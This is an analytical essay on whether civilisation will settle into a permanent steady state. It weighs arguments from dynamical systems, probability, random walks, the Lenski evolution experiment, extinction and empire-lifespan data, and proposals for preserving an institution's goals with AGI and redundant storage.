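The share moves between 10% and 90%, and each swing takes about 23 times as long as the one before. It reaches a low around the year 111, a peak around 2,580, another low around 59,600 and another peak around 1.4 million. In the year 300,000 it moves by about a hundredth of a percentage point per century. People alive then would surely think that history had ended, but the share would still be rising towards its next peak. If the yearly change were instead inversely proportional to the square of the elapsed time, the share would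 settle. Historians can't tell these two cases apart by observing that change has slowed, because it slows in both.

Finally, some features of the world may settle much earlier than others, or settle while others never do. Technology could reach a plateau while the three value systems in the game above kept replacing one another. The distribution of power could become fixed while relations between the powers alternated between friendship and hostility.

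Mathematicians disagree about what counts as an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have some chance of leading to it, and that no part of it be superfluous. He shows that every smooth system with a limited space of states has at least one attractor under this definition. Baumann's three quantities all have upper and lower limits, so they may have an attractor in this sense. That gives little reason to think history must end somewhere, because the attractor may be the entire space. One of Milnor's examples is a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. It comes arbitrarily close to every place on the circle but never settles near any of them, and its only attractor is the whole circle.

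### What the model leaves out

The basic model leaves out chance, although Baumann says it could be added, which would completely change some of the results above. Mobilia points out that in a finite population without switching, random fluctuations destroy the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Eventually one type dies out by chance, the type it used to beat has no enemy left, and soon only one type remains. Adding chance therefore changes the model's prediction from three systems taking turns forever to a singleton.

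Chance can also dislodge a world from an attractor. Milnor gives the example of a point that always moves forward round a circle but slows to a stop at one place, like a clock hand that stops at twelve. Wherever the hand starts, it ends at twelve, so twelve is an attractor. But if something pushes the hand slightly past twelve, it goes all the way round again. A society could be like this if its institutions recovered from every shock except those in one direction.

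Global shares of power also leave out geography, such as whether rivals are neighbors or live on different continents. Three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* compete in the same circular way, and Mobilia reports that two of them soon go extinct in a well-mixed environment, while all three survive if they are spread out in space.

New value systems are a more serious difficulty. The list p has a fixed number of places, so anyone using the model must name every value system in advance. A list drawn up in 1500 would have had no place for Lutherans. Reserving a place with a share of zero for every system that might exist wouldn't help, because under a rule like the one for the Builders and Contemplatives, a share of zero stays at zero. The rule would have to include some rate at which people invent new values or convert to them without outside pressure. Judging by the numbers from the game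 with switching, the eventual outcome may depend on that rate, which nobody knows.

The model also assumes that the three quantities contain everything relevant. If two worlds have the same p, c and a, the rule gives them the same future, even if one has just lost half its people to a plague and the other is crowded. Adding population, climate, borders and laws to the state would help, but it would gradually make the model as complicated as the history it was meant to simplify.

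The last problem is that an attractor is where a system goes from many starting points, but history has only one, and Baumann notes that it may not lie in the basin of any attractor. Nobody can rerun history from slightly different beginnings to find out. The idea can still be useful because nobody knows the exact present state of the world, and the different starting points can stand for the states it might be in. If they all led to the same endpoint, it would not matter which one was real. If a boundary between two basins divided them, someone who knew the rule by which the world changes perfectly still couldn't say how history ends.

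## Does enough time guarantee a steady state?

Someone who doesn't know what rule history follows might still expect it to settle, because there is so much time for that to happen. The world could go thousands of years without reaching a steady state, but if such a state is permanent, the world only has to reach it once.

### Three versions of the argument

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that if a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will probably have entered one after enough years. Given how long intelligent life could last, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this a "solid reason" to expect society to eventually stabilise some of its features.

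In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik imagines a golf ball rolling around a course at random. It might eventually fall into a hole, where it would stay until something knocked it out or destroyed the course. The hole stands for goal preservation, in which a civilisation prevents its goals from drifting, except perhaps in ways those goals approve of. Tomasik adds that the ball may never fall in, or may be easy to knock out.

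MacAskill's essay for Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, but only to answer people who expect civilisation to stay in flux because it always has been. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, yet it always ends up in a slot, so past flux does not guarantee future flux.

These comparisons rely on different mechanisms. A roulette ball stops because friction uses up its energy, while a golf ball in a deep enough hole stays there even if the wind never drops. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on the causes of change weakening. He argues that they will, because new technology could let rulers escape death, choose their successors' values and prevent rebellions. Tomasik's version doesn't depend on that weakening, so it is closer to a pure argument from time.

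Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Some states of the world are permanent, so a world that enters one never leaves it.
2. While the world is outside these states, its chance of entering one in the next year never falls below some fixed figure greater than zero.
3. Civilisation lasts long enough, and nothing else ends it first.

It follows that the world will almost certainly enter a permanent state, but none of these writers goes this far. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, for example, speak only of "some features". A society that permanently banned one kind of weapon would fit their conclusion, even if everything else about it kept changing.

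### Does the yearly chance stay above zero?

If the chance of entering a permanent state is h each year, the probability of having entered one after n years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If the yearly chance of entering a steady state is 0.1%, the chance that it has happened is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. A smaller yearly chance only delays the result. If it were one in a billion, the average wait would be a billion years, which is short compared with the trillions of years that life in space might last. The argument works as long as the yearly chance eventually rises above some minimum greater than zero and stays there, so it doesn't matter that nobody in the Stone Age could have fixed the values of the whole world.

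The chance of entering a steady state might keep falling over time. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom points out that a pattern of repeated collapse and recovery will end with probability one, unless the chance of breaking out of it falls to zero fast enough. The same condition applies to a world that drifts outside every steady state.

The table shows the probability of having entered a permanent state in three invented cases. The yearly chance of entering one starts at 0.1% in each case, and t is the number of years from now.

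| Years from now | Chance stays at 0.1% | Chance falls as 1/(1,000 + t) | Chance halves every 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 83% | 51% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 99% | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 51% |

In the last column, the probability never gets much above 51%, even after trillions of years. If the chance falls smoothly, the yearly chances for the whole future add up to only about 0.72, which makes the probability of ever settling 1 − e^(−0.72), or about 0.51. Almost half of these worlds never settle. In the middle column, the yearly chance also shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum grows without limit, so the world is certain to settle eventually.

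The chance might fall for ordinary reasons. It might be easiest to take over the world while everyone lives on one planet. People who had narrowly escaped a permanent tyranny might also get better at preventing the next one.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that many stable states don't seem too unlikely at present. They think that if all of these states ever became permanently very unlikely, this would suggest that at least some minimal stabilisation had already happened. For example, if a federation kept every would-be tyrant from power for a billion years, its defences would be a very stable feature of the world.

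This is a good defence of their conclusion that some features will stabilise, but weaker support for the claim that history will reach a steady state. For example, if settlers spread too far apart to coordinate, they would lock in the absence of a world government, but each settlement could keep changing its values and fighting its neighbours indefinitely.

The yearly chance is also unknown, and it might always be zero. An observer who thinks 0.1% and zero are equally likely should give a steady state a probability of 50%, however long the future is. If 3,000 years pass and nothing settles, the observer should reduce this to about 5%, because a world with a yearly chance of 0.1% would rarely go that long without settling. Our own past may not justify a similar update, since the chance may have been close to zero only because the necessary technology did not exist.

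### Can the world leave again?

Now suppose that unstable periods last 1,000 years on average and stable ones last 10,000. The world is then stable for 10,000 / 11,000 of the time, or about 91%. A historian living at a random date would probably see no important changes and might conclude that history had ended, even though every stable period eventually ends.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant institution built with AGI would have few ways to fail. The main limits they see are alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and physical events that disrupt the whole universe, such as a Big Rip, in which the universe's expansion tears everything apart. As far as they know, standard cosmology predicts no such event. If they are right, a steady state might last a billion years before ending, which is permanent for most purposes.

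However, if the institution has any other fixed chance of failing, the argument from time works against it. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers an AI that modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct. Yudkowsky says such an AI is guaranteed to go wrong, because each modification has an independent chance of failure.

A regime can avoid this fate only if its risk of failure falls fast enough, which is Bostrom's condition with the roles reversed. Making each period of rule longer than the last is not enough. Suppose the leaders in MacAskill's example, who turn ten secure years into twenty and then forty, have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step. After ten steps they would have ruled for over 10,000 years, but they have only a 35% chance of getting that far and are certain to fail eventually. If their risk of failure instead starts at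 10% and halves at each step, they have about an 81% chance of never failing.

The possibility of leaving a steady state matters even more if civilisation spreads out. Suppose there are a hundred independent settlements, each with a 0.1% chance per year of entering a steady state. If none can ever leave, it takes about 5,200 years on average for all hundred to settle. But if each settled one has a 0.01% chance per year of leaving, then in the long run all hundred are settled at the same time only about 0.007% of the time, even though each one is settled about 91% of the time.

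### Would a drifting world find a stable state?

The second premise also assumes that a drifting world keeps coming within reach of a stable state. It might not if there are very many possible states and few are stable.

Mathematicians study a simple version of this problem called a random walk. A walker starts at a point on a grid and moves to a neighbouring point at each step, with every neighbour equally likely. In *Pólya's Random Walk Theorem*, Novak calls a walk recurrent if it returns to its starting point with probability one, and transient if it does not. George Pólya proved that the walk is recurrent in one dimension (a line) and in two (a flat grid), but transient in three or more.

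MathWorld's *Pólya's Random Walk Constants* gives the probabilities that the walker ever returns:

| Dimensions | Probability of ever returning |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

According to MathWorld's *3-Dimensional Random Walk*, a walker in three dimensions is not certain to return to its starting point or reach any other given point, even with unlimited time.

The number of dimensions matters because it affects how fast the walker's chance of being back at the start falls. After n steps, the walker is typically about √n steps from the start. The number of points within that distance grows in proportion to n in two dimensions and n^1.5 in three, so the chance of being back at the start on step n falls roughly as 1/n in two dimensions and 1/n^1.5 in three. The sum of these chances over all steps grows without limit in two dimensions but stays finite in three.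 The last two columns of the earlier table differ in the same way. The chance shrinks in both columns, but it shrinks fast enough for the world to drift forever in only one of them.

In history, each dimension could be one independent way values can differ, such as attitudes to religion, property or animals. Values differ in far more than three ways, so if they drifted at random and only one exact combination was stable, the world might well never reach it.

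This objection is weaker if stability doesn't require an exact combination. Suppose stability depends only on how much military power one group has and how much that group wants to keep it. The group's views on religion, property and animals then make no difference. A random walk in a hundred dimensions that only has to reach the right values in two of them behaves like a two-dimensional walk, so it is certain to reach them eventually. If AGI could stabilise a wide variety of values, as *AGI and Lock-in* argues, many large regions of the space of possible states would be stable, and the size of that space would matter much less.

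One could also object that Pólya's grid is infinite, while the number of possible value systems may not be. A random walk among a finite number of states eventually visits all of them if it can get from any state to any other, but this can take a very long time. If a value system consists of answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions, there are about 10³⁰ of them. A world that changed one randomly chosen answer each year would need something like 10³⁰ years to reach a particular one, far longer than a trillion (10¹²) years.

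Even on an infinite line, where the walker is certain to return to its starting point, the average time it takes is infinite because a small proportion of walks take so long. An event that is certain to happen eventually may still not happen in the limited time a civilisation has.

The best reply to the random-walk objection is that people act on purpose, not at random. A golfer can get a ball into a hole that it would never reach by rolling around. If some group wants a permanent order, knows how to build one and has enough power, it hardly matters how many other states the world could be in.

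But people can also steer away from permanence, and a slight tendency either way is enough to change the result. Suppose a walker takes random steps along a line, towards or away from a target 100 steps away. If each step has a 51% chance of being towards the target, the walker is certain to reach it, after 5,000 steps on average. If each step has a 51% chance of being away from it, the chance of ever reaching it is about 2%. The outcome then depends much more on what people want than on how much time they have.

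### Might extinction come first?

Civilisation might also be destroyed before it settles into a steady state. Bostrom points out that extinction is permanent, so its cumulative probability can only rise with time, whereas a posthuman civilisation might later revert to something like the present human condition.

Humanity could therefore go extinct before it reaches a steady state of the living. If each outcome has a constant yearly chance, the probability that the steady state comes first is its chance divided by the sum of the two. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the probability that humanity will fail to survive the next five centuries at 30%. This estimate rests partly on the controversial "Doomsday argument", so it is mainly an illustration here. A constant yearly risk of about 0.07% would give that 30%. If the yearly chance of reaching a steady state were 0.1%, extinction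 would come first about 42% of the time. More time would make it more likely that one of the two had happened, but would not change the probability that extinction came first.

The odds are worse if people can leave every steady state except extinction, because extinction only has to happen once. In the earlier example, the world settles once in 1,000 years and becomes unsettled again once in 10,000. If it also has a 0.01% yearly risk of extinction, but only while it is unsettled, then on average it will go through ten long periods of stability before everyone dies, after a total of about 110,000 years.

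Baumann suggests that if civilisation drifts forever, or just for a very long time, extinction may be all but inevitable, because drift will at some point produce a dangerous combination of values and technology. For example, a sect that wanted to end all life would be harmless in an age of swords but could be fatal in an age when any small group can design a plague.

He has doubts about this argument, which he calls very abstract. The risk of extinction might decrease over time even if drift continues. He also thinks it is really hard to kill everyone, since a pandemic or nuclear war would probably miss some people in remote villages, on submarines, in planes or on the International Space Station. (The people in planes and on the space station could not stay there for long, so the villages and submarines are better examples.)

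Baumann's argument has the same form as the argument for a steady state, and the same weakness. It works if the yearly risk of extinction stays above some minimum, but not if it falls fast enough. Bostrom gives several reasons why it might fall. Superintelligent planning could protect a civilisation, and self-sustaining colonies in many solar systems would be harder to destroy all at once. Also, if the most dangerous inventions all arrive within a few centuries, anyone still alive afterwards will have survived them. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every 500 years, the probability of extinction ever happening would again be about 51%.

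Even if Baumann's argument is right, the risk of extinction isn't necessarily high today. In *How can we influence the long-term future?*, he notes that if a steady state is far away, most of that risk lies in the distant future. It might come from technologies that nobody can foresee, in which case people alive now may have little influence over it.

The argument from time is much easier to defend if extinction counts as a steady state, as it does for Baumann. The argument then holds even if the yearly chance of settling falls to zero, provided that the yearly risk of extinction does not. But the conclusion is less interesting, because it would be true even if the world kept changing for a million years without settling and a plague then caused extinction.

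### What the argument establishes

The argument from time is valid, and it shows that a steady state can be very unlikely in any given century and still be almost inevitable over a long enough future. So even if history is not about to settle, it may still settle eventually. But the argument depends on three assumptions for which a long future is not evidence: that permanent states exist, that the world keeps having a chance to enter one, and that civilisation survives until it does.

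The argument also doesn't show when a steady state would arrive or which values would last. Tomasik imagines a small mammal, 50 million years ago, who notices that tails have been getting longer and concludes that they will keep doing so. He suspects that people who expect compassion to keep growing are making a similar mistake. He thinks values could drift so far before a civilisation manages to preserve its goals that those goals would seem almost completely alien to people today.

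## Has anything in nature or history settled so far?

If a drifting system tends to reach a stable state given enough time, biological evolution should have reached one by now. Baumann raises this objection himself. Life has existed for more than three billion years, yet the mix of animals and plants on Earth has not settled into an equilibrium or a cycle. He adds in a footnote that some species have changed very little over long periods. Horseshoe crabs, for example, look much like fossils hundreds of millions of years old.

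Some features of life have lasted even longer. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, the rules by which cells turn DNA sequences into proteins, and this code is older than the last common ancestor of bacteria, plants and animals. The biologist Francis Crick called it a frozen accident. A mutation that changed the code would alter most of an organism's proteins at once and probably kill it, so the code has stayed almost the same without anything enforcing it. Evolution therefore fits Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's modest conclusion that some features will stabilise, but it is a poor precedent for everything settling.

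### Bacteria in an unchanging flask

Perhaps evolution continues only because the environment keeps changing. *Running with the Red Queen* describes an older view of natural selection as hill climbing, in which a species improves until it reaches the best available form, then stops until conditions change.

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that can test this view. He put *E. coli* into twelve flasks with a little glucose. Each day, researchers move 1% of each culture into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The food, temperature and routine stay the same. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples that researchers can revive and compare with their descendants. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), the experiment has reached 82,000 generations, which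 would take humans about two million years.

A biologist in the late 1990s might have expected the bacteria to reach their optimum after a few thousand generations, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*. To see whether they had, researchers let evolved bacteria compete with a reference strain in the same flask, and define fitness as the growth rate of the first divided by that of the second. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two equations to the first 50,000 generations. In both, w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

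- Hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)
- Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Both curves flatten with time, but only the first has an upper limit, of about 1.70. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions to see which equation better predicted later gains (*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, 2015). They used nine of the twelve populations because the standard test no longer worked on the other three.

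| Generations | Gain predicted by hyperbolic curve | Gain predicted by power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Average fitness rose in all nine populations over both intervals. The total gain was somewhat larger than even the power law predicted, so if the power law is wrong, it probably overestimates how much fitness gains slow.

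Under the power law, the bacteria would become twice as fit as their ancestor after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. The rate of improvement eventually falls roughly as 1/t^0.9, which is slightly slower than 1/t, so the predicted gains add up without limit. A physical limit must exist, since no bacterium can divide infinitely fast, but it may be very far away. Wiser and his co-authors extended the curve over millions of generations and got growth rates that some bacteria already reach in ideal conditions.

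These results depend partly on how fitness is measured. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) recalculated it per daily cycle instead of per generation and found the same long-term trend, although the two measures ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every time point. *The stagnation paradox* adds that a fitter strain need not do better on its own. The evolved populations produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows separately. The trend shows that later bacteria keep outcompeting earlier ones when the two grow together. This is the kind of change that matters here, because a steady state requires newcomers to stop winning.

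The populations haven't converged with one another either. Lenski and colleagues found that a typical pair still differed in fitness by several per cent after 60,000 generations. One population had both the lowest fitness and the smallest gains, and they suspect that its earlier mutations left it with fewer ways to improve. All the flasks had contained citrate from the start, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat it in these conditions. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in another population evolved the ability to eat it. An observer at generation 30,000 would have had good reason to think that this would never happen.

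Lenski's experiment removed one cause of change, a varying environment, and the bacteria still evolved. But mutations continued, and bacteria cannot try to stay the same, whereas a civilisation that wanted to preserve its values could look for errors and correct them. The laboratory still has the ancestral strain in a freezer, and Lenski could have undone all the evolution in the flasks at any time by restarting them from that strain. This does not show whether a mind or an institution could restore its goals in a similar way.

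### Do survivors become safer?

The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen studied change on a much larger scale. In 1973 he published several pages of survivorship curves, which plot how many members of a group of organisms are still alive at each age. *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2010) explains that he put the numbers on a logarithmic scale to see whether the curves became straight lines. If every species in a group has the same constant risk of extinction, δ, the number left after time t is

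N(t) = N₀e^(−δt)

where N₀ is the number at the start. The logarithm of N then falls in a straight line. As *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains, the line would get steeper with age if old species were at greater risk, and flatter if young ones were.

Van Valen's lines were mostly straight, with exceptions such as mass extinctions. A species that had survived for ten million years seemed no safer than one that had just appeared. His explanation is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Whenever a species improves, its rivals, predators and parasites adapt in response, so it has to keep evolving to survive.

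These curves are relevant because an order can be permanent only if its risk of failure falls fast enough over time. If Van Valen was right, a species that had survived for millions of years was no less likely to go extinct than a new one.

Other researchers dispute his law. Saulsbury and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Paleosynthesis' *Age-dependent extinction*, say that age has a widespread effect on extinction risk and that young species are usually at the greatest risk. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, replies that it is unclear whether this pattern is general. He adds that it would be compatible with the Red Queen hypothesis, since young species often live in small areas, which makes them vulnerable. *Origins of Biodiversity* concludes that there is some evidence that risk rises with age and some that it falls.

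The effect of age on survival may also depend on circumstances. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports no clear effect of age on insect extinctions in two calm periods, but a strong one during the crisis about 252 million years ago, when older lineages were more likely to disappear. In its statistical model, a value of 1 means that age makes no difference. The estimates for the calm periods were 2.3 and 1.8, with ranges that included 1, and the estimate for the crisis was 9.2, with a range of 2.4 to 18.7. The ranges are wide enough that age may have mattered somewhat in the calm periods too. Still, surviving for a long time under one set of conditions apparently did not protect lineages when the conditions changed.

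A decline in risk might also be too slow to end change. According to *Decline in extinction rates*, the overall extinction rate has fallen approximately as the reciprocal of time during the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years. When a rate falls this way, as many extinctions occur between years 200 million and 400 million as between years 100 million and 200 million. Baumann's example of change that keeps slowing but never stops has the same form. The decline is compatible with Van Valen's law, which compares old and young species rather than earlier and later periods of Earth's history.

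These findings show only that survival doesn't automatically make anything safer. A civilisation could still become safer with age, because it may be able to foresee extinction and plan against it, which a species cannot do.

### Empires and dictators

States can plan, but their record is not much better. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires from more than three thousand years of history. Their lifetimes fitted the pattern Van Valen had found in fossils, with a risk of collapse that did not depend on age. They lasted about 220 years on average, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.45%. At that rate, an empire has roughly a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten thousand.

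In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues used data on hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. Their possible explanations include environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich an elite at everyone else's expense.

| Risk of ending as age increases | Reported examples |
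|---|---|
| Rises | Premodern states in their first two centuries; insects during the crisis 252 million years ago |
| Stays the same | Most of Van Valen's fossil groups; Arbesman's empires |
| Falls | Many fossil species, according to Saulsbury and colleagues |

An order could become permanent only if its risk of ending fell over time, and neither study of states found such a fall. But every state in the data relied on mortal rulers and on soldiers who could change sides, and most had neighbours who could invade. Applying these results to a future where those conditions differ requires knowing why the states ended.

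*AGI and Lock-in* groups the reasons regimes end or change into foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, changes in technology or society that favour new values, and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost the Second World War. Outsiders can also undermine a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier.

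Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Stalin's successor denounced him three years after his death, and China began to allow private business within a few years of Mao's death. But *AGI and Lock-in* cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

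These findings are less contradictory than they seem, because Caplan explains why two unusually secure regimes changed their ideology, while Sandberg estimates how long an average dictator stays in office. Many dictators lose power in coups or revolts long before old age matters.

The small effect also depends on the other dangers that dictators face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictator has a yearly risk of 7% of being overthrown and 3% of dying from ageing. The average rule lasts 10 years, and ending ageing would extend it to about 14. If better surveillance first reduced the risk of overthrow to 1%, the average rule would last 25 years, and ending ageing would extend it to 100. Sandberg's figure therefore shows that ageing is only a small part of the danger to today's average dictator, but not how much longer a dictator would rule if several dangers disappeared together.

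### Values that lasted and values that changed

A long-lived institution can also change what it stands for. Christianity has kept its name and many of its texts, but Tomasik thinks early Christians would probably consider at least many of today's liberal forms heretical. He also sees some stability, since certain core principles appear in every human culture. He attributes this partly to human brains being similar and slow to evolve.

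In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives ancient China as an example of lasting values. Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for the favour of rulers until the Qin dynasty unified the country in 221 BC, adopted Legalism and burned its rivals' books. The Qin fell after fifteen years, and the Han dynasty then made Confucianism the official doctrine. It remained central to Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years.

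This is an impressive record, though later Confucians changed the doctrine considerably and it lost its official position in the twentieth century. A purge also does not guarantee that the doctrine it favors will last. The Qin were ruthless and had an enormous empire, but their preferred doctrine did not remain official.

Purges have destroyed values more successfully than they have preserved them. MacAskill also discusses the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. In 1209 the pope launched a crusade against them, and by the later Middle Ages the crusade and the Inquisition had wiped them out. The Catholic Church has since lost most of its political power in the region, but the Cathars have not come back. Eliminating a set of values, like the extinction of a species, can be permanent even if those responsible later lose power. Enough purges could therefore shrink the range of values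 without making any of the surviving ones secure.

Surveys give a more precise picture, but only of the recent past. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used the answers of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 to examine whether trade, travel and rising incomes were making national values more alike. They found that values had diverged globally, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Values related to tolerance and self-expression had diverged the most. Neighbouring countries, however, had become more similar.

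So forty years of growing contact didn't produce worldwide agreement, and values were still changing. Forty years is a very short time, though, and the surveys measure what people think rather than how much power they have. The results also don't rule out a multipolar steady state, since each region could become more uniform and then stay different from the others.

People may be poor judges of whether their own values have settled. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or how much they expected them to change in the next ten. They report that people of all ages thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on. In one experiment, participants would pay about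 60% more to see their current favourite band in ten years than to see a band today that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

These experiments are about individuals over a decade, so they can't show that civilisation will never settle. They do suggest that a generation's feeling that its values are final is weak evidence that they are. If people could deliberately lock in their preferences, some might do so because they wrongly expected never to want anything else.

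Newer research examines whether technology is already making beliefs more uniform. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, describes a loop between people and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The models learn beliefs from human writing and repeat them to users. The users then write text that reflects those beliefs, and developers train new models on it. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop entrenches existing views and could lock in false ones. They tested the idea with simulations and records of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In the records, they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new versions.

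One would expect this if the loop exists, but it is weak evidence of lock-in. A new version might attract different users or change what people use the chatbot for, and either could make conversations less diverse without changing anyone's values. People also get their beliefs from family, work and rival media. The simulations show that, under certain built-in assumptions, such a loop can narrow beliefs, but they can't show how strong it is in the real world. Of the studies here, this one is the most directly about new technology and covers the shortest period.

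### What does past change imply?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability, because its main causes could disappear. For instance, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and machines that enforced its rules would not age. They also note that a world government has only recently become technologically feasible, so we can infer little from its absence so far about whether one is likely. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives similar reasons for expecting the causes of change to weaken.

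Tomasik puts the burden of proof on people who say that "this time is different". He thinks our descendants will plausibly be as different from us as we are from the mammals of 50 million years ago, and he expects their values to be equally different. He argues that it would be very surprising if, of all the forms of life in Earth's history, twenty-first-century people happened to be the ones whose values lasted for billions of years. He compares expecting this to believing that one is the smartest person alive, which is almost certainly false for anyone who believes it.

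This argument is a good reason to doubt that present values will last, since they are only one set among all those that have existed or will exist. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that any values will ever last, because if some generation does fix its values, it will be unusual too. Tomasik says that values might be locked in permanently at some point, though probably not soon.

The historical record alone can't settle whether the causes of change are removable. Regimes may fall for a few removable reasons, or complex societies may always produce new causes of collapse. Past empires would have fallen under either theory, since nobody had removed the usual causes, so their fall doesn't favor one theory over the other. Cases in which one cause was absent are more informative, but they support different conclusions.

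Japan is some evidence for the first theory. It almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was quite isolated, and *AGI and Lock-in* cites its decision to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853 as an example of outside influence. The policy lasted while one cause of change was mostly absent and ended when that cause returned. Lenski's bacteria are some evidence for the second theory, since they kept evolving in a constant environment. Neither case comes close to testing what would happen if all the known causes of change were absent at once. Nobody has observed such a world, so both theories lack direct evidence.

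Technology could also remove causes of stability. If human values have stayed partly the same because human brains are similar and change slowly, minds that people can redesign would lack that source of stability. Tomasik points out that a computer's goals are much easier to edit than a person's. He concludes that AGI might make values drift much faster than they do now unless people make vigorous efforts to preserve goals.

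## Could a mind or institution keep the same goals indefinitely?

Past institutions that tried to preserve their goals had to rely on texts and mortal people. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine a more determined effort once AGI exists, in which an institution stores its goal in a mind, protects that mind from errors, employs AI systems that share the goal, and brings back old versions of them to check for drift. Whether anyone would want to build such an institution, and whether rivals or natural disasters would destroy it, are separate questions.

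### Storing the goal

People have usually preserved goals by writing them down. The Bible's writers have more influence today than people who lived before writing existed, but nobody can find out what they would have thought about moral problems that new technologies create, such as whether parents may choose their children's genes. Later readers have to settle such questions themselves, and their own values can affect their answers.

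If engineers learn to copy a human brain into software, a technique known as whole-brain emulation, an institution could keep copies of its founders and consult them whenever a difficult new question came up. Otherwise, it could keep an AGI that had discussed borderline cases with the founders at length and had enough data about them to predict what they would have said. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

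On a computer, a mind is a long string of zeros and ones. Anyone can copy such a string exactly, but faulty hardware or radiation occasionally flips a digit. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong only when at least two copies are. The probability of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

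or 0.03%. Each further pair of copies makes an error about thirty times less likely.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% |
| 7 | 0.00003% |

Real computer memory is much more reliable than this. Suppose that each digit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, and that the institution resets all copies to the majority value every night. If it keeps three copies of a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ digits) for a billion years, it should expect about two million errors. If it keeps five, the chance of even one error is about 0.01%. Without the nightly reset, flipped digits would accumulate until the majority was wrong.

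Computation needs protection too, since an error in one step affects the next. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest performing each step several times on different hardware and passing on the most common result. The repetitions needed per step grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles the repetitions per step.

All these calculations assume that errors are independent. If there is also a 0.1% chance that a single cause corrupts every copy at once, the error rate cannot fall below 0.1%, however many copies there are. For example, a meteor could destroy every copy stored on one computer. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places, on Earth and later in space, and replace any that it lost. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day, and rebuilds a lost site within a day.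 The chance of losing all five at once during a billion years is then only about 0.04%. This figure does not apply if an enemy attacks all five sites at once, so the method protects against accidents but not deliberate attacks.

Storing twenty-five copies of everything, five at each of five sites, would be expensive, but the institution would need that many copies only of its most important records, such as the minds of a few judges.

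### Finding loyal staff

Somebody has to act on the stored goal, and human employees also want other things, such as survival, status and sex. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI systems could pursue the institution's goal more single-mindedly. They call a system aligned if it pursues the goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated human would, and its failures are honest mistakes. An aligned system might lose a file or misjudge a budget, but it would never try to bring the institution down. An institution with copies of everything could recover from nearly all such mistakes.

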